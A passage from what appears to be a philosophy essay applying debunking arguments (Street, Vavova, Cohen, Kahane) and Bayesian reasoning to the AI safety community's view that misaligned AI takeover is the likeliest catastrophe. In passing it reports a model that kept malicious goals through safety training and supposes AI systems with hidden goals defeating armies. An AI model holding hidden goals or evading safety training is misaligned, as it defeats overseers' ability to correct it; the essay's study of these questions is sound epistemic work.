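If both hold, the person's belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. Suppose a thermometer reads 30°C. If a second, working thermometer reads 20°C, that is evidence that it isn't 30°C outside. If the owner instead finds that the first thermometer has been stuck at 30°C for years, she loses her reason for believing it is hot but learns nothing about the weather. Debunking arguments are like finding that the thermometer is stuck. An argument that AI systems could never coordinate with each other would be more like the second thermometer, because it would be evidence against takeover itself.

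The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but nobody thinks this discredits relativity. Kahane argues that the suspect process must explain the belief so completely that good reasons play no part, and that it must also explain why the person still holds the belief. Marx's illness might have prompted him to look for good reasons, and those reasons might then have kept him convinced.

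Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses a debunking argument on a much larger scale. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, since creatures that neglected their young left fewer descendants. Moral realists believe that truths about value hold whatever anyone thinks, and Street asks how selection's influence relates to those truths. If there is no relation, people who rely on their values could reach the truth only by luck, like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry them. A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street thinks this is poor science, because caring for children would have helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not it was good.

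There is more hope that beliefs about the probability of AI takeover are connected to the truth, because that probability depends partly on how AI systems behave, and researchers can observe this and change their minds. The view that takeover would be *worse* than a human power grab is closer to Street's subject, value judgments. Kahane points out that debunking is most damaging to beliefs that rest only on intuition. Someone who feels that a future run by machines would be worthless, but can't say why, has more reason to question the origin of her belief than someone who has an estimate of how often training produces hidden goals.

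### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to do his graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. It disturbed Cohen to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

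In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like this should change someone's mind. The answer can't be "always", because accidents of birth and education influence nearly everything people believe. Vavova imagines a woman who watches a short video in an experiment, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leaves convinced that it works. The experimenters later write to tell her that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video that primed them to find the data compelling, and that she may have been one of them.

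She can't argue that she must have been in the other half because pet therapy works, since that assumes what she now has reason to doubt. The experimenter could also have been primed by somebody, but has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

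By this standard Cohen should have worried. He had picked Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and he thought the two universities equally good. Since their students reached opposite conclusions, at least one university was probably leading its students to the wrong one, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had a reason if Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction had been very charismatic and his Oxford counterpart dull, because he could then have suspected that charisma had swayed the Harvard students.

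White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case. He believes his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, and the cause of this belief is also a good reason for it. According to Vavova, White thinks cases like Cohen's are troubling only because other intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but the beliefs would still be suspect. If that is right, a community can't dismiss questions about its history by pointing out that its members agree.

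Suppose one of two equally bright twins studies computer science, joins a campus AI safety group and comes to think that misaligned takeover is the most likely catastrophe, while the other studies politics and comes to think that a coup is. If they think their educations prepared them equally well to answer the question, both are in Cohen's position. But the first twin knows more about how training can go wrong, and the second knows more about how armies change sides. Each has better grounds for her estimate of the danger she studied than for her ranking, because the ranking also depends on her estimate of the danger she didn't study.

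Srinivasan doubts that anyone can turn worries like Cohen's into a proof. She imagines a critic who says that she has feminist beliefs only because of a left-wing education. She would answer that she didn't simply believe what she was taught, but reflected on women's experiences, including her own. The critic would reply that only a feminist would consider this method superior. Neither of them could settle the matter without arguing about feminism itself. Srinivasan adds that the debunkers' own principles also have a history. For example, people who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely to accept that a belief isn't knowledge if the method behind it could easily have led to a false one.

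But she thinks a believer who resists the critic still has to assume that they were lucky in their history, and that it gave them a better way of forming beliefs than other people's histories gave them. A safety researcher who says that the arguments convinced them, and that their friends on LessWrong had nothing to do with it, is assuming the same thing. They may be right, but a critic can reasonably ask why they think so.

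### The argument applied to takeover

The case for debunking the community's emphasis runs as follows:

1. Founding texts, neglectedness and skills caused the community to emphasise takeover.
2. They would have done so whether or not takeover is the likeliest route to an AI catastrophe.
3. If people would have held a view whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
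4. Therefore, the community's emphasis is no evidence that takeover is the likeliest route.

The first premise is well supported if "emphasis" means effort. Dewey's account of Open Philanthropy's grants shows that the supply of machine-learning researchers influenced where the money went, and Karnofsky chose accidents over misuse largely because he could see what to work on. The premise is less well supported if "emphasis" means belief, because the arguments in *Superintelligence* persuaded people, which isn't like taking a drug that causes a belief. Garfinkel found that many machine-learning researchers who heard a summary of the case were unmoved, so hearing the idea wasn't enough to produce the belief. People who first met the idea by accident may also have since found better reasons for it, as Marx might have done.

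There may also not be much belief to debunk, since respondents in the 2020 survey were, on average, far from sure that takeover was the main route.

Premise 2 is difficult to test because it is about what would have happened if the facts had been different. For effort, it seems close to true. Karnofsky, for example, funded work on catastrophic accidents without thinking them very likely. If power grabs had been the bigger danger, there would still have been a shortage of alignment researchers, and a machine-learning doctorate would still have been poor preparation for studying coups.

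The premise is only partly true of belief. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before anyone had trained a modern language model, so the behaviour of these models can't have influenced them. The founding texts would be the same if such models had turned out to be perfectly obedient, but their readers would probably have changed their minds to some extent. Most respondents in 2020 had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario since joining the field, and Hutchinson cites the good behaviour of recent models as a reason to worry less about takeover. So people do revise the belief in response to evidence, though perhaps slowly.

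Kahane quotes Derek Parfit making a point much like premise 3. Nearly everyone cares more about future pain than past pain, and evolution would have given us this attitude whether or not it was justified. Parfit concluded that this explanation doesn't settle whether the attitude is justified, and rules out only the argument that it must be justified because everyone shares it. Premise 3 seems right, but it applies fully only if the causes would have been *equally* likely to produce the belief whether it was true or false. If premise 2 is only partly true, we need to know how much evidence is left.

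### How much the community's belief is worth

Let *H* be the claim that takeover is the main route to an AI catastrophe, and *B* the fact, granted for the sake of argument, that the community believes it. Bayes' rule says how much *B* should change the odds on *H*:

odds on *H* after learning *B* = odds on *H* before × P(*B* | *H*) ÷ P(*B* | not *H*).

P(*B* | *H*) is the probability that the community would believe in takeover if takeover really were the main route, and P(*B* | not *H*) is the probability that it would believe this anyway. Someone who has a list of five routes and no reason to favour any of them might start at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the community would have a 90% chance of believing a truth about takeover and a 30% chance of believing a falsehood, its belief triples the odds, to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The more likely the belief was in any case, the less it adds:

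| P(*B* given *H*) | P(*B* given not *H*) | Odds multiply by | Probability of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |

A debunking argument moves us down the table. Even a completely successful one only brings the probability back to 20%, where it was before we considered the community's belief. To push it below 20%, the argument would have to show that the community was more likely to believe in takeover if takeover wasn't the main route than if it was, and nothing in the field's history suggests that.

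Discounting the community's belief also doesn't weaken the direct arguments. Suppose a reader starts at 20%, studies Carlsmith's case for takeover along with the case for coups, and thinks that what she found is four times as likely if *H* is true as if it is false. That takes her to even odds, or 50%. If she then multiplies her odds by 3 for the community's belief, she reaches 75%. A debunker who persuades her that the right multiplier is 1.125 brings her down to about 53%, which is still far above 20%.

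She probably shouldn't have been at 75% in the first place. If the community believes in takeover because of the same arguments she has just read, she has counted them twice, once when she weighed them herself and again when she was swayed by how many people accept them. So the debunker mostly removes confidence she had no good reason to have.

Some people's opinions are harder to explain away by their origins. Davidson, for example, studies coups but calls AI takeover more important. The founding texts may have influenced him, but attachment to his own work would have pushed him the other way. His statement is therefore better evidence than the same statement from someone who has spent ten years on alignment, though "more important" can mean worse as well as more likely.

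### Can the arguments be checked?

One could reply that people who can assess the arguments don't need a consensus. A mathematician who has worked through a proof doesn't care how her colleagues came to believe the theorem. White makes a similar point about reasoning in general. If people always needed independent proof that their reasoning was reliable, they could never trust any of it, so at some point they have to rely on it without such proof.

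However, the case for worrying about takeover depends partly on qualitative judgments. The Effective Altruism Forum comment *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* complains that effective altruists don't appreciate how qualitative their arguments are, or how dangerous this is in a group that selects for people who find them convincing. The commenter agrees with some of the arguments but has at least mixed feelings about most of them. Careful readers can check every step of an argument and still disagree if it depends on judging whether safe systems are "much harder" to build than ones that only look safe. They may then rely on what seems plausible to them, which can depend on the people they spend time with.

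A long argument also filters out unconvinced readers. Suppose it has five steps, and at each step half of the remaining readers are unconvinced and stop. Out of 1,000 people, about 31 finish, and all of them accept the conclusion. Everyone who had engaged with the whole argument would then agree with it, even if it were bad. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *but have they engaged with the arguments* thought that selection among belief systems would produce effective structures like this whatever their members intended. Kahane reports a similar suspicion about philosophers, nearly all of whom accept a famous thought experiment against the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates don't find it convincing, and few of those go on to become philosophers.

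### Which arguments got written down

Even a reader who checks every argument can only check those that someone has made, and which ones exist depends on the history of the field. Suppose that researchers produce one good argument for every 20 person-years of work, whichever danger they study. After 1,000 person-years on takeover and 40 on power grabs, she will find 50 good arguments about takeover and two about power grabs. She could verify all 52 and still not know which danger is greater, because the difference in number reflects only how much work people did on each.

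Street makes a version of this point against people who hope to correct their values by reflection. She argues that people can judge some of their values only by relying on others, so if evolution distorted them all, the values they use to look for errors are distorted too.

Safety researchers are in a better position than this, because some of their tools come from outside the field. Singh's research on why soldiers join coups and the records of past coups owe nothing to Bostrom. Researchers look for scheming in AI systems partly because of the founding texts, so the field's history influences which experiments they run, but it has much less influence on the results. One model kept its malicious goals through safety training, and a newer one took harmful actions less often than its predecessor. What the researchers had read determined neither result. It can more easily affect how they interpret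 results, as researchers who compared studies of scheming with ape language research warned.

Arguments that nobody has made yet are harder to deal with, because they can't be checked. Someone who wants to compare the two dangers fairly could spend a week trying to write the best case for power grabs before deciding that the published one is thin. She could also allow for how much work has gone into each case, since two good arguments from 40 years of work may be a more worrying sign than 20 from 1,000 years.

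### Everyone's beliefs have a history

Kahane warns that anyone who uses a debunking argument should first make sure that it doesn't apply to their own views. He gives the example of Peter Singer, who suspects that people oppose euthanasia because they grew up in a society shaped by Christianity. Nietzsche would have said that Singer's utilitarianism was itself a leftover of Christian morality.

It's easy to explain anyone's views in the dispute over AI by where they came from. Staff at AI companies earn a great deal from systems they would have to consider dangerous if they accepted the case for takeover risk. Many machine-learning researchers have barely thought about the question. Superforecasters made their reputations on short-range questions, where a good rule is to expect little change. Critics who built careers on studying biased algorithms have a reason to see speculative dangers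 as a distraction, and people who took up the issue of power grabs in 2025 may have been reacting to the news from Washington. Some of these explanations may be unfair, but they are no more speculative than the explanation that safety researchers worry about takeover because they read *Superintelligence* at 19.

Debunking only one side can produce almost any answer. Suppose the reader who starts at 20% also hears from a group of sceptics who deny that takeover is the main route, and that their denial, taken at face value, would multiply her odds by 1/3. If she decides that they would probably have denied it anyway, their denial multiplies her odds by about 0.78 instead (a 70% chance of denying it if *H* is true, against 90% if it is false).

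| | Sceptics at face value | Sceptics debunked |
|---|---|---|
| Community at face value | 20% | 37% |
| Community debunked | 9% | 18% |

A reader who debunks only the community ends up at 9%, and one who debunks only the sceptics ends up at 37%. If she trusts both groups or debunks both, she stays near where she began. The gap comes entirely from whom she chooses to suspect, and she is likely to be most suspicious of the people she already disagreed with. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) starts from the observation that most of what people believe comes from the word of others, so unequal suspicion can distort many of their beliefs.

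A reader who treats the groups alike can still end up giving one more weight. Vavova's test allows this if she has a reason that doesn't assume the answer, and a better track record can be such a reason. But the AI experts' record is better than the superforecasters' on the speed of progress, which is hardly a reason to trust them more about whether a misaligned AI or an ambitious president is the more likely danger.

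The founding texts may well have influenced the 20% starting figure for takeover too, by affecting which routes people think to list separately. The figure came from a list of five routes, and someone who divided misuse into coups, terrorism and crime would have started with a longer list and a lower figure.

### Deferring and checking

A donor or student who has no time to study the arguments has to rely on other people. She should give almost no weight to the number of alignment researchers or the amount written about takeover when judging which route is most likely. People who have explicitly divided the risk among the routes are a better guide, and she should include some from outside the community, such as the experts Saeri and colleagues questioned. If the community's apparent certainty moved her from 20% to 43%, she should move most of the way back. She shouldn't conclude that takeover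 is a myth, because that would mean deferring to the critics, whose beliefs also have a history.

None of this has to change what she does, because the community's advice on where another worker or dollar would help most is based on more than probability.

Someone who has checked the arguments about takeover can keep whatever confidence they give her, but she should remove any confidence she added because so many colleagues agree. She should then look for independent signs that she judges this kind of argument badly. She could ask, for example, whether she would have accepted an equally loose chain of reasoning about nuclear war, or whether she has ever rejected an argument for takeover that her friends liked.

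Most people in the field have their own reasons for some of their beliefs and take others on trust. An interpretability researcher may have good reasons to think that training can produce hidden goals, but take it on trust that a system with such goals could defeat an army and that generals would refuse to help a president seize power. The debunking argument weakens only the two beliefs she takes on trust. Her ranking of takeover above coups depends on all three, so she should be less sure of it than of her belief about hidden goals.
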